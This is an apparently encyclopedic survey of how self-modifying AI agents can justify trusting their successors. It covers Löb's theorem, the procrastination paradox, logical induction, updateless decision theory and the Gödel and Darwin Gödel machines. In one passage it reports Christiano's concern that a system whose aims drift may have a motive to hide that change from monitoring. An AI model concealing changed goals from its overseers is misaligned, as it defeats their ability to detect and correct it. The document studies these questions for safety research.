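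An easier option is to keep the part that decides on replacements unchanged and check that each new version leaves it alone. Engineers then have to establish only once that this part's proofs can be trusted. Another option is to require less of a new proof checker. Milawa, an existing theorem prover, accepts a replacement for its entire checker if given a proof that the new one accepts only statements the old one could have proved, though the new one may be much faster.

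### A series that descends without end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction gives every agent its own system. The controller uses *T*₀, its successor *T*₁, the next *T*₂, and so on forever. In the simplest version, each *T*ₙ is Peano arithmetic plus axioms stating that whatever *T*ₙ₊₁ proves is true. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a proof that exactly one sequence of systems fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each system depends on the next without end.

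Unfortunately, all the systems in that sequence are inconsistent. If one system is inconsistent, so is the one before it, because the earlier system proves that the later one is consistent and can also prove that it isn't, by displaying the contradiction. Let *E* be the statement that all the systems from some point on are consistent.

1. Add *E* to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, and take a system *T*ₘ beyond that point. It is consistent.
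2. *T*ₘ proves that *T*ₘ₊₁ is consistent, and therefore that all later systems are. So *T*ₘ proves *E*.
3. A consistent system that includes arithmetic proves *E*, so *E* does not contradict arithmetic.
4. Arithmetic plus *E* has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it must be inconsistent, so arithmetic alone disproves *E*.
5. But *T*₀ proves *E*, by the reasoning in step 2. *T*₀ is therefore inconsistent, and the same argument applies to every other system in the list.

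The repair adds a condition that arithmetic can prove for each number but not for all numbers at once. Let *ψ*(*n*) say that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The axioms of *T*ₙ now say that if *ψ*(*n*) holds, then whatever *T*ₙ₊₁ proves is true. A machine can confirm *ψ*(*n*) for any particular *n*, so it follows unconditionally in *T*₇ that whatever *T*₈ proves is true. Proving *ψ*(*n*) for all *n* would amount to proving ZFC consistent, which arithmetic cannot do. Step 2 fails because it needs this general claim.

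To see why the repaired systems are consistent, suppose ZFC contained a contradiction and the first proof of one had the number 1,000. Then *T*₁₀₀₀ would be plain arithmetic, *T*₉₉₉ would be arithmetic plus trust in arithmetic, and the whole list would be an ordinary countdown, which is consistent. So if *T*₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would have to be consistent. ZFC can prove this implication. If *T*₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could also prove that it was, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent ZFC could do that, which contradicts the implication, so *T*₀ must be consistent.

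### The procrastination paradox

The repaired systems never contradict themselves, but they prove things that are false, and the procrastination paradox shows how. Suppose its button orders a replacement for a worn pipe in the factory, and any day will do. Version *n* of the controller runs on day *n* and reasons in *T*ₙ. It waits if it has a proof in *T*ₙ that, if it waits, the button will get pressed on a later day. Otherwise it presses the button. On day 0, version 0 reasons as follows:

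1. If I wait, version 1 will take over tomorrow, and it will either press the button or wait.
2. If it presses the button, the button gets pressed after today.
3. If it waits, it has a proof in *T*₁ that the button will get pressed on a later day.
4. Whatever *T*₁ proves is true, so in that case too the button gets pressed after today.
5. Therefore, if I wait, the button will get pressed.

This is a valid proof in *T*₀, so version 0 waits. The same argument applies to every later version, so version 1 waits because of *T*₂, and version 1,000 waits because of *T*₁₀₀₁. The button never gets pressed, even though every version has proved that it will be.

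No contradiction appears, because any number of days without a press is compatible with a press on some later day. Logicians can interpret such a system only by adding extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. The button is pressed on a day with one of those numbers, but that day never arrives, so the press doesn't help with the pipe.

Step 4 is the trust that the Löbian obstacle prevents. With it, every version approves its successor and has a proof of success, but the pipe eventually bursts. Too much trust may be harder to notice than too little, because rejecting an upgrade leaves an obvious gap in what the agent can do, while a procrastinating agent has proofs that it will succeed.

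The paradox defeats Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's descending series and any agent that has line 3 for its own system. It also affects Christiano's probabilistic logic and, as *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows, agents with reflective oracles. Each of these agents asks the oracle about a machine that checks whether this agent or any later one presses the button. If none ever does, the machine runs forever, and the rules allow the oracle to give any answer about such a machine. The oracle may answer that the press is certain, and every agent then waits.

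Parametric polymorphism still works if the goal has a deadline. The controller would have to prove that the present code or one of its next *K* replacements presses the button. Since *K* could be 0, the proof must cover the case in which the present code has to press it, and a controller that waits can't prove that. The operating system example is safe for a similar reason, because its goal covers a definite number of updates. Neither approach lets an agent hand over a task that only has to get done "eventually".

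### Trust that covers only what must never happen

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a series that he and Christiano made safe by asking for less trust. Each system assumes only that the next one is consistent:

$$T_n=\mathrm{PA}+\big(\psi(n)\rightarrow \mathrm{Con}(T_{n+1})\big)$$

PA is Peano arithmetic, and Con means "is consistent". Knowing that the successor's system is consistent is enough for a goal like "the acid never overflows". Suppose that system proved that the tank never overflows, but it did overflow on day 4,000. A simulation of the factory up to that day would show the overflow. Arithmetic can check a simulation, so the successor's system would also prove that the tank overflows, which would make it inconsistent. The controller's system proves that the successor's is consistent, so the controller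 can conclude that the overflow never happens. This assumes that a computer could simulate the factory with a limited amount of work per day.

The button has no such test, since nothing that happens on a single day can refute "someone will press it eventually". Step 4 therefore fails, and version 0 presses the button. All these systems prove only truths, provided ZFC is consistent. Each is still slightly weaker than the one before it, because it proves one fewer consistency statement. But Fallenstein shows that, by one standard measure of mathematical strength, the decline stops after finitely many steps.

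A factory also has to make parts, and Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to expected utility by discounting later rewards. Suppose the first day's output counts for 1/2 of the total score, and each later day's counts for half as much as the day before. Everything after day 10 together counts for at most 1/1,024. If the new code's designer claims that it will score at least 0.45 and its real score is 0.44, ten days of output are enough to refute the claim, whatever happens later. A claim that one plan is at least as good as another therefore becomes a claim of the "never" kind, because if it is false, it can be refuted in a finite time. Discounting also gives the controller a reason not to put off pressing the button, since a press today counts for 1/2 and a press tomorrow for 1/4. An agent that cares equally about every day in an endless future cannot use this method.

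Trust can't extend much further along an endless series. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from the result that no program can list an infinite series of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent systems, each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent. A 2-consistent system is consistent and also avoids certain kinds of false theorem. They ask whether more complicated series could exist, and find that the answer depends partly on how one encodes the series in arithmetic. Such series would be of little use to a controller, because it would need a program to write down its successors' axioms.

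### The same problem inside the world

Fallenstein and Soares use a model like Orseau and Ring's, in which the agent's later versions are ordinary parts of its environment. Such an agent needs a reason to trust even its own unchanged code. In their version of the button problem, waiting doesn't change the agent's code, so the agent can procrastinate forever without modifying itself, and banning rewrites would not prevent this.

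The model also exposes a problem for the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is better than carrying on as before. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine runs into the Löbian obstacle and also has trouble making this comparison. It cannot prove that its proof system is consistent, and if the system is inconsistent, carrying on might lead the machine to "prove" and adopt the best possible policy by luck. Because it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better. Their agent avoids the comparison problem because it compares each proposal with a fixed default action, such as doing nothing.

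### Acting on what may be asserted

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, changes what counts as permission to act. He starts with a helper that only looks for proofs. Suppose it reports having proved in *F* that opening valve 2 is safe, but doesn't show the proof. The controller can conclude that the statement is provable but not that it is true, so it has to get the proof and check every line.

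Weaver shows that the obvious remedy, a rule that a statement's provability licenses whatever the statement itself would license, covers too few cases. The controller might prove "either valve 2 is safe or it is provable that valve 2 is safe" without knowing which half is true. Either half alone would license the action, but the combined statement does not. The controller might also prove that for each day there is a proof that the valve is safe on that day, without being able to prove that the valve is safe every day.

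Weaver therefore adds a new term, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. Every statement implies that it is assertible. If "*φ* or *ψ*" is assertible, then *φ* is assertible or *ψ* is, and if every instance of a general claim is assertible, so is the claim. He leaves out the principle that whatever is assertible is true. The enlarged system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because it requires the system to infer from a statement's being provable that it is true, and this system infers only that it is assertible. A further rule lets the controller act on "*φ* is assertible" wherever it could act on *φ*, which resolves both awkward cases.

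Engineers build the rule in as a standing order. It is similar to an order to install any code that relies on proofs in *F*, but it covers more situations. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the rule won't permit an action on the basis of a false statement of arithmetic. Consistency alone is not enough, because Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but its enlarged version proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. When the controller reasons about assertibility, it also has to give up the classical law that every statement is either true or false.

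All this works if the second agent reasons but does not act. In the factory, the controller could rewrite the code that searches for proofs, while the code that opens valves stayed fixed and acted on the search results. This would allow a good deal of improvement, since searching is most of the work, but the controller still could not let a new kind of code operate the valves.

A second agent that acts is much harder to approve. Weaver's solution adds an infinite list of numbers, *κ*₁, *κ*₂, *κ*₃, ..., each larger than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't descend forever, but they can fill any finite part of the list, as 5, 4, 3 do, so the axioms produce no contradiction. The first agent may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible through *κ*₁ layers, meaning it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that the acid stays in the tank. The second agent needs only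 *κ*₂ layers, and trusting its proof adds the missing one. Weaver suggests thinking of *κ*₁ as some very large unspecified number, and expects any solution to need something similarly odd unless the problem changes.

The procrastination argument appears to work here too. If the second agent presses the button, the goal is true and therefore assertible any number of times over. If it waits, it has proved the goal assertible *κ*₂ times over, which gives the first agent the *κ*₁ layers it needs. Both agents may therefore wait, as may every later agent. Weaver's safety theorem does not prevent this, because it covers only ordinary numbers of layers.

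### Weaker axioms for knowledge and belief

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) works with the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief, in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Most of them include positive introspection, the axiom that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. This is the third of the three facts in Löb's proof, so Löb's theorem follows for any agent that can consider sentences about its own knowledge. The standard logics of knowledge also include the axiom that whatever is known is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement. The standard logic of belief includes the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, but Löb's theorem implies that it believes one.

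Ahrenbach drops positive introspection, so step 1 of Löb's derivation fails. An agent in either of his two logics may know something without knowing that it knows it. In the stronger logic, the agent believes something only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows it. In the weaker logic, it believes something only if some evidence supports the claim that it knows it. He argues that this approach suits a cautious agent with imperfect information. It suits the controller less well, because a system as strong as *F* automatically has positive introspection.

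A shorter argument, which philosophers call the knower paradox, does not need positive introspection. Let *S* be the sentence "the agent does not know *S*". If the agent knew *S*, then *S* would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know *S*. But this conclusion is *S* itself, so the logic has proved *S*. Ahrenbach's logics keep the standard rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows *S*, which is a contradiction.

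The argument uses only that rule and the axiom that whatever is known is true, and both of his logics include them. He shows that Löb's theorem does not follow from his axioms, but he insists that a realistic agent must be able to consider sentences like *S*. Once the logics allow such sentences to be known, they become inconsistent. The argument does not affect the axioms for belief, because beliefs may be false. For the same reason, learning that a successor believes its plan is safe does not settle whether the acid will stay in the tank.

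## Trusting future reasoning by probability and experience

A belief that may be false can still be good evidence. If the new code assigns a 99% probability to its plan keeping the acid in the tank, the controller has some reason to expect the acid to stay there. The problem is to determine how strong that reason is. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that he did not show that agents who reason this way can approve their successors.

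### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Ideally, the controller would check whether its successor's beliefs are true. But in 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could also express "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was false. In "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic" (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

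Their system gives every sentence *φ* a probability *P*(*φ*). These probabilities are coherent, which means that they obey the usual laws and that every theorem gets 100%. The language also has a symbol for *P*, so some sentences are about the system's own probabilities. The reflection principle connects the two:

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\;\Rightarrow\;P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

Here *a* and *b* are any two fractions, and the corner marks show that the inner sentence mentions *φ* by name. In words, if the probability of *φ* lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does. Suppose the system assigns a probability of 70% to the claim that valve 2 is safe. It is then certain that this probability lies between 69% and 71%, between 69.99% and 70.01%, and within every other such interval, but it does not have to be certain that the probability is exactly 70%.

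This tiny amount of slack avoids the liar paradox. Let *G* be the sentence "*P*(*G*) is less than 0.5". If *P*(*G*) were 0.4, the system would be certain that *G* was true, so *P*(*G*) would have to be 1. If *P*(*G*) were 0.6, the system would be certain that *G* was false, so *P*(*G*) would have to be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. At 0.5, the system is certain that *P*(*G*) is within any given distance of 0.5, but it assigns a 50% chance that *P*(*G*) is slightly below 0.5. *G* is true only if *P*(*G*) is below 0.5, so 0.5 is the right probability for *G*.

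"Slightly below" means below by an infinitesimal, a positive amount smaller than every ordinary fraction. Ordinary arithmetic has no infinitesimals. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every system of this kind puts all its probability on interpretations with the kind of extra numbers that appeared in the procrastination paradox.

Christiano and colleagues proved that suitable probabilities exist, using the same kind of fixed-point theorem as the proof for reflective oracles, but they did not show how to compute them. The principle also guarantees only that the system knows what its probabilities are, not that they are good ones.

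A more surprising limitation is that the system obeys the reflection principle but cannot believe that it does. Suppose it were certain that its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle. It could then reason about *G* as follows:

1. If *P*(*G*) is less than 0.5, then I am certain that it is.
2. In that case I am certain of *G*, so *P*(*G*) is 1, which is not less than 0.5.
3. Therefore *P*(*G*) is at least 0.5, and *G* is false.

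The system would therefore give *G* a probability of 0. By the reflection principle, it would then be certain that *P*(*G*) is less than 0.5, and therefore certain of *G*. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* extends this contradiction to any probability above zero. The result came from an attempt to build a system that starts with a little confidence in its own principle and gains more by repeated updating, which can't work because updating never raises a probability of zero. A controller of this design would assign zero probability to a correct description of its own reasoning, so it could not use that description to approve an exact copy of itself.

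The principle is little help with decisions either. If the controller is certain that it will keep valve 4 shut, it assigns probability zero to opening it. The laws of probability then don't constrain what the controller expects to happen if it opens the valve. It might expect a disaster, keep the valve shut for that reason, and never find out that opening it was safe.

### A market in mathematical claims

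In Christiano and colleagues' system, every theorem already has a probability of 100%. A real controller changes its mind as it thinks, which standard probability theory doesn't allow for. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every theorem does, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be just as sure of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to such claims before anyone has worked them out, and improves them over time.

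"Logical Induction" treats a probability as a price. A share in a mathematical sentence *φ* pays $1 if *φ* is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them, while computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at each day's prices. The number of steps a trader takes to work out its strategy for day *n* may grow with *n*, but no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

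A trader exploits the market if there is a limit to what it could lose but no limit to what it could gain. Each day, its shares are valued under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. On day 9 the trader might still be down $4.50. From day 10 onward every share is worth $1, so the trader is up $5 on day 10 and $50 on day 100, and its profit keeps growing.

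Traders can also make money on claims that nobody ever settles. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares in *φ* at 20 cents each and ten in *ψ* at 30 cents each. Once there is a proof that at least one of the two claims is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if no proof ever establishes which.

Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as a market that no trader with limited computation can exploit. This relaxes an older standard of rationality, which requires that nobody be able to sell you a set of bets on which you are sure to lose. You fail the older standard if someone else knows a theorem you haven't thought of, because that person can take your money by betting on it.

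Their algorithm sets prices by working out how the traders will respond to them. A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so if it would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, there is a price in between at which it does neither. Another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, extends this to many sentences at once. The algorithm combines the traders into a single firm, admits more of them each day, and caps what each can lose. On day *n* it chooses prices at which the firm's trades can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the firm's total gains can never exceed $1. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

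The controller can use this directly. Let statement *n* be that the new code keeps valve 4 shut throughout simulated day *n* whenever the gauge reads above 90. Suppose every statement is true, but the simulations take longer and longer, so that the result for day 100 will not arrive for centuries. If the price of statement *n* on day *n* kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy at that price, wait for the simulation to finish, collect $1 and repeat. The price on day *n* must therefore approach $1 as *n* grows, long before the simulation could confirm the statement. The inductor comes to expect the new code to behave safely without having to predict its other commands, as Vingean reflection requires.

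The inductor also comes to trust its axioms this way. Suppose it works with Peano arithmetic and considers, on day *n*, whether any proof of up to 2ⁿ symbols leads to a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, the probability it assigns to there being no such proof approaches 100% as *n* grows. The same holds for any other length a computer can calculate from *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program that assumed every system was consistent would do as well on this test, but an inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent systems, often long before anyone could find the contradiction. Its probability that arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length never reaches 100%, so there is no conflict with Gödel's theorem.

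### Believing what one will later believe

The inductor handles liar sentences much as Christiano and colleagues' system does, but without infinitesimals. For example, the prices of the sentences "on day *n*, the price of this sentence will be below 80 cents" approach 80 cents, and get so close that no trader can predict which side they will fall on. The remaining uncertainty is an ordinary small number that shrinks over time.

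Garrabrant and colleagues' self-trust theorem deals with the inductor's later beliefs. They summarise it roughly as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{now}}\big(\varphi\mid P_{\mathrm{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p$$

The left side is the probability that the inductor gives *φ* today, given that it will later give *φ* a probability above *p*. ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero".

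Let *φ* be the claim that next month's plan will keep the acid in the tank, and suppose the controller gives it 30% today. A long analysis will finish next week. The controller thinks the analysis has a 1 in 4 chance of raising its probability to just over 90% and a 3 in 4 chance of lowering it to 10%. The average, 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, matches today's figure, and a related theorem shows that an inductor learns to keep the two equal. If the controller supposes today that it will give *φ* more than 90% next week, its probability for *φ* on that supposition should already be at least about 90%, three times the original figure.

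To see why, suppose the controller's answer on that supposition were only 60%. A trader could then buy a share in *φ* for 60 cents, on terms that cancel the deal unless next week's price is above 90 cents. If the deal is canceled, the trader loses nothing. Otherwise, it sells the share for a profit of more than 30 cents. If the controller kept making this mistake, plan after plan, the trader could make unlimited profits, which is impossible against a logical inductor.

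This is a weaker form of line 3, the statement that whatever *F* proves about the acid is true. The controller only has to accept that when it later finds something very likely, it probably has good reason, not that its later conclusions are always right. It can trust a later self that uses the same algorithm and axioms in this way, so there is no countdown.

The theorem has an exception. Let *φ* be "next week I will give this sentence less than 50%". If the controller supposes that its probability next week will be 50% or more, it should give *φ* almost no chance today, because the supposition makes *φ* false. To allow for this, the precise theorem replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. If the controller supposes only that next week's probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives *φ* roughly 50%. An inductor can therefore trust its later self in general and still disagree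 with it about paradoxical sentences like *φ*.

### What the theorem leaves out

These results hold only in the long run. The errors shrink, but Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how fast, and they describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". For the controller, the lack of good bounds may matter more than the amount of computation required. It must judge a single rewrite, and it has no result it can use to check whether it has reasoned long enough for its trust in that rewrite to be sound.

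The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, as the algorithm defines them. If radiation flips a bit in the cabinet next week, the computer's output will no longer be what the algorithm specifies, and the theorem gives no reason to trust it. The theorem doesn't apply to new code that uses a different algorithm either. Two inductors can settle permanently on different probabilities for claims that their axioms leave open, even if one has run for much longer.

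A later self can have accurate beliefs and still act badly. Suppose a controller loses 1 point by servicing a pump today but saves 3 points if tomorrow's version finishes the job. If today's version expects tomorrow's to leave the job unfinished, it does better to skip the service. If every version expects this of the next, they all skip it, and their expectations are all correct. They would gain 2 points each time if they trusted one another, but more accurate beliefs would not help them. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats an agent's successive selves as players in a game and gives an example in which they keep punishing one another in a stable pattern.

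### One's own judgement as a wise peer's

Paul Christiano doubts that an agent needs a special principle of self-trust. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on Arbital, he proposes that an agent treat its own judgements like those of wise peers. A peer's opinion is evidence, and may be strong, but new considerations can overturn it. He observes that people have no axiom of self-trust either, and trust themselves as far as experience has shown them to be trustworthy.

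Suppose the controller has, according to its records, approved 95% of the plans that later proved safe and 5% of those that proved unsafe. It gives a new plan even odds of being safe, then approves it. Approval is 19 times as likely for a safe plan as for an unsafe one, so the odds of safety rise to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. Then an alarm goes off that is 50 times as likely if the plan is unsafe. The odds drop to 19 to 50, a probability of about 28%, and the controller should stop the plan even though it approved it. An agent with line 3 could not treat its own verdict this way, because a proof that the plan is safe would make it certain of the plan's safety regardless of the alarm.

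Christiano applies this to the sentence *X*, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". If he learns that he assigns *X* 49%, he can tell that *X* is true, so he now believes it. His earlier judgement was evidence about *X*, but once he knows the exact probability he can work out the answer without it. He compares this to learning "I assign *Y* a probability of 49%; also *Y*", after which anyone would believe *Y*.

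His treatment works well if *X* refers to the probability he had before he looked. But if it refers to his current probability, *X* becomes false as soon as he believes it, and learning that he believes it is a reason to stop. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, this back-and-forth ends near 80%. Using Christiano's view, he can work out which way to adjust his probability after each discovery, but not where it will settle.

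The same approach applies to successors. An agent deciding whether to build another agent that shares its goals can estimate how much good the new agent would do, just as it estimates other quantities. If it estimates as well as a person, it has no reason to get this one systematically wrong. Christiano therefore sees little use in special rules for approving successors unless they improve the agent's predictions, and he thinks researchers can leave the problem to later AI systems.

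Christiano therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky, who argues that risk accumulates over many rewrites. Christiano replies that only a few rewrites matter. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply an AI's efficiency by more than 13, and by then it can design AI so much better that the earlier work is obsolete. Even if each rewrite carries a 1% risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster across all ten is 90%. He also expects older versions to be able to watch new ones at work. Such monitoring is less reassuring for the errors that worry him most, in which a system's aims change slightly and it then has a motive to hide the change. He thinks these errors are much rarer than ordinary bugs, but he offers this only as a judgement.

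Christiano acknowledges that his proposal leaves unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, what exactly the agent then knows, and what kind of theory could accommodate that knowledge. He would also like to understand how the result of reasoning can count as evidence.

Logical induction gives part of an answer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to have reason to believe new ones whose proofs were beyond him. An inductor likewise comes to believe new claims from any easily generated series whose claims keep turning out to be true. But its guarantee holds only in the limit, whereas Hardy could rely on Ramanujan after a limited number of checks.

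### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

Demski and colleagues consider actions rather than beliefs. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance, and that a set of properties tiles if the agent's earlier moments trust its later ones in this way.

Many ordinary agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that decides by its updated beliefs will refuse. Before the toss, the same agent would choose to rewrite itself into one that pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict by having the agent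 take the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy in which it rewrites itself. They assume only that a policy's value depends on how the agent outwardly behaves. Any policy with rewrites then has a counterpart that produces the same behavior without them and is worth just as much. They find the result unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything at the start has no later self whose choices it needs to trust. Such an agent also violates the Vingean principle.

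Dai's original version chooses one response at a time, which is more realistic but can cause coordination failures. Suppose you must press a red or a green button, then forget which you pressed and choose again. You get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If you think there is an 80% chance that you press red on the other occasion, the expected value of pressing red is $4 and that of pressing green is $2, so you press red. An agent in this position has a reason to rewrite itself, so any tiling theorem has to rule out such cases.

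The most interesting theorem in *Understanding Trust* does this with five assumptions. In the factory, they would be roughly as follows:

- A rewrite fixes the controller's response to one other observation and cannot set off further rewrites.
- Forcing a later response is worth the same as only pretending to, if the later controller would respond that way anyway.
- The controller knows that it will choose by comparing expected utilities, though it need not know what it will choose.
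- It expects the later response that looks best on its own to fit best with what it does now.
- It expects "whatever later turns out best" to be worth at least as much as the best response it could name today.

Suppose the controller could rewrite itself so that it always shuts valve 4 at a reading of 95. If it would shut the valve at 95 anyway, the second assumption makes this rewrite worth the same as leaving its code alone. Under the last assumption, leaving the choice open is worth at least as much as fixing any particular response. The other assumptions let the controller equate that open choice with what it will actually do. The rewrite is therefore never strictly better than leaving the code alone. The controller reaches this conclusion without knowing what it will do at 95, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle.

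Demski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the last assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The controller must estimate the value of its later action as well as if it could predict that action, though it does not have to predict it. The proof also requires the agent to have beliefs about its own beliefs. Christiano and colleagues' probabilistic logic could handle such beliefs without contradiction, but not in a form that a computer could run.

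Logical induction is computable, so it is the natural next step, but it does not yet work with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent follows the commitments its earliest beliefs would have favoured, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues want the agent to use what it has since worked out whenever that helps. They model this with a version of the coin game in which the coin may be biased and you first see some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what you would do after those particular tosses, you should use them too, and pay if the chance of heads seems below 10/11. If it averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay.

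Another obstacle is the length of the sentences involved. For a reasoner that learns by thinking, the counterpart of an observation is its whole state of belief. On any day, an inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all its later prices would be far longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat has devised a variant with extra rules for such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would yield a tiling theorem for agents that learn by thinking, though they expect even that to be "woefully unrealistic". Demski is studying how an agent can trust itself as the simpler case, and hopes to clarify when people can justifiably trust AI, according to the page *Abram Demski* from MATS, a research training programme.

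He and his co-authors expect to loosen the limit on rewrites considerably but not to remove it. A learning agent can try a change for a day and see how it works out. But it can never finish observing the consequences of a change that alters its behaviour forever, so it cannot learn from experience whether such a change was good.

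## How working self-modifying systems do without the proofs

Engineers already run programs that rewrite their own code, and they do so without a tiling theorem. Most of these programs try out a change, score the result, and keep the change if the score is good enough. Several are named after an older design that required a proof before each change to itself.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with two programs. One acts in the world, as the controller's present planner does, and the other searches for proofs. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the searcher axioms about the hardware, the starting code (including the searcher itself), the environment and the machine's utility function, which also counts the cost of computing. The searcher looks for a proof of what he calls a target theorem:

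$$u(\text{switch at }t)\;>\;u(\text{do not switch at }t)$$

Here *u* is the machine's expected utility over the rest of its lifetime. The time *t* is slightly in the future, because checking the proof and preparing to switch both take time. If the machine finds a proof early enough, it waits for *t* to pass and then switches to the new program, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

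The searcher runs programs that write proofs. In the simplest case, each program's share of the time halves with every extra bit of its length, as a program's weight does in Solomonoff induction. The search is slower than the best proof-writing program by a constant factor, but for a 40-bit program that factor is about a trillion. The machine may rewrite the searcher to reduce this delay, once it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile.

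Some target theorems should be easy to prove. If a small edit would double the speed of a subroutine, and the machine will run for a long time, the edit is worth the few steps it takes. The machine can prove this without calculating the exact utility of making the edit or of leaving the code alone.

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes any better rewrites it might find later. A machine that switches has therefore proved that switching now is better than waiting for another rewrite, provided its axioms are consistent. The proof also covers any changes the new program later makes, because they affect its expected utility.

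Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this switching rule underspecified. The machine has to assign a value to continuing without the rewrite. That value depends on proofs it has not found yet, and the rule does not specify how to reason about them. The Löbian obstacle prevents the machine from assuming that those proofs will be right. Schmidhuber also offers a looser rule, under which the machine switches if it proves that the rewrite is no worse, but this rule requires the same value.

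Everitt and colleagues use the machine as an example of an agent that changes its policy, but it may also replace its utility function, though only if it can prove that the new one is better by the standards of the old. A single proof must therefore establish that the successor performs better and that it still serves the present goal, whereas none of the later systems requires both.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. He adds that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. This seems too strong, since people adopt unproved improvements all the time. The proofs are also only as good as the axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that such an agent must assume prior probabilities for its environment, which makes its proofs about the world no more reliable than a statistical calculation. If the controller has an axiom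 that valve 4 sticks once in a million days, but it really sticks once in a hundred, a valid proof can lead the controller to adopt a rewrite that floods the factory.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a working self-modifying system until language models could act as capable agents. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) drop the demand for proof and test each change on programming problems. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proven to help. For example, a tool that runs tests would seem to help a coding agent, but a tool designed for one set-up may confuse an agent in another.

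The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a small body of code that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent can rewrite this code but not the model. At each iteration the system picks a parent from an archive of all the usable agents so far. Agents with high scores or few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy then tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes into the archive, and further tasks give a better estimate of its score.

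After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks Zhang and colleagues used from SWE-bench, a collection of real Python software problems. The original agent solved 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view files a few lines at a time, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

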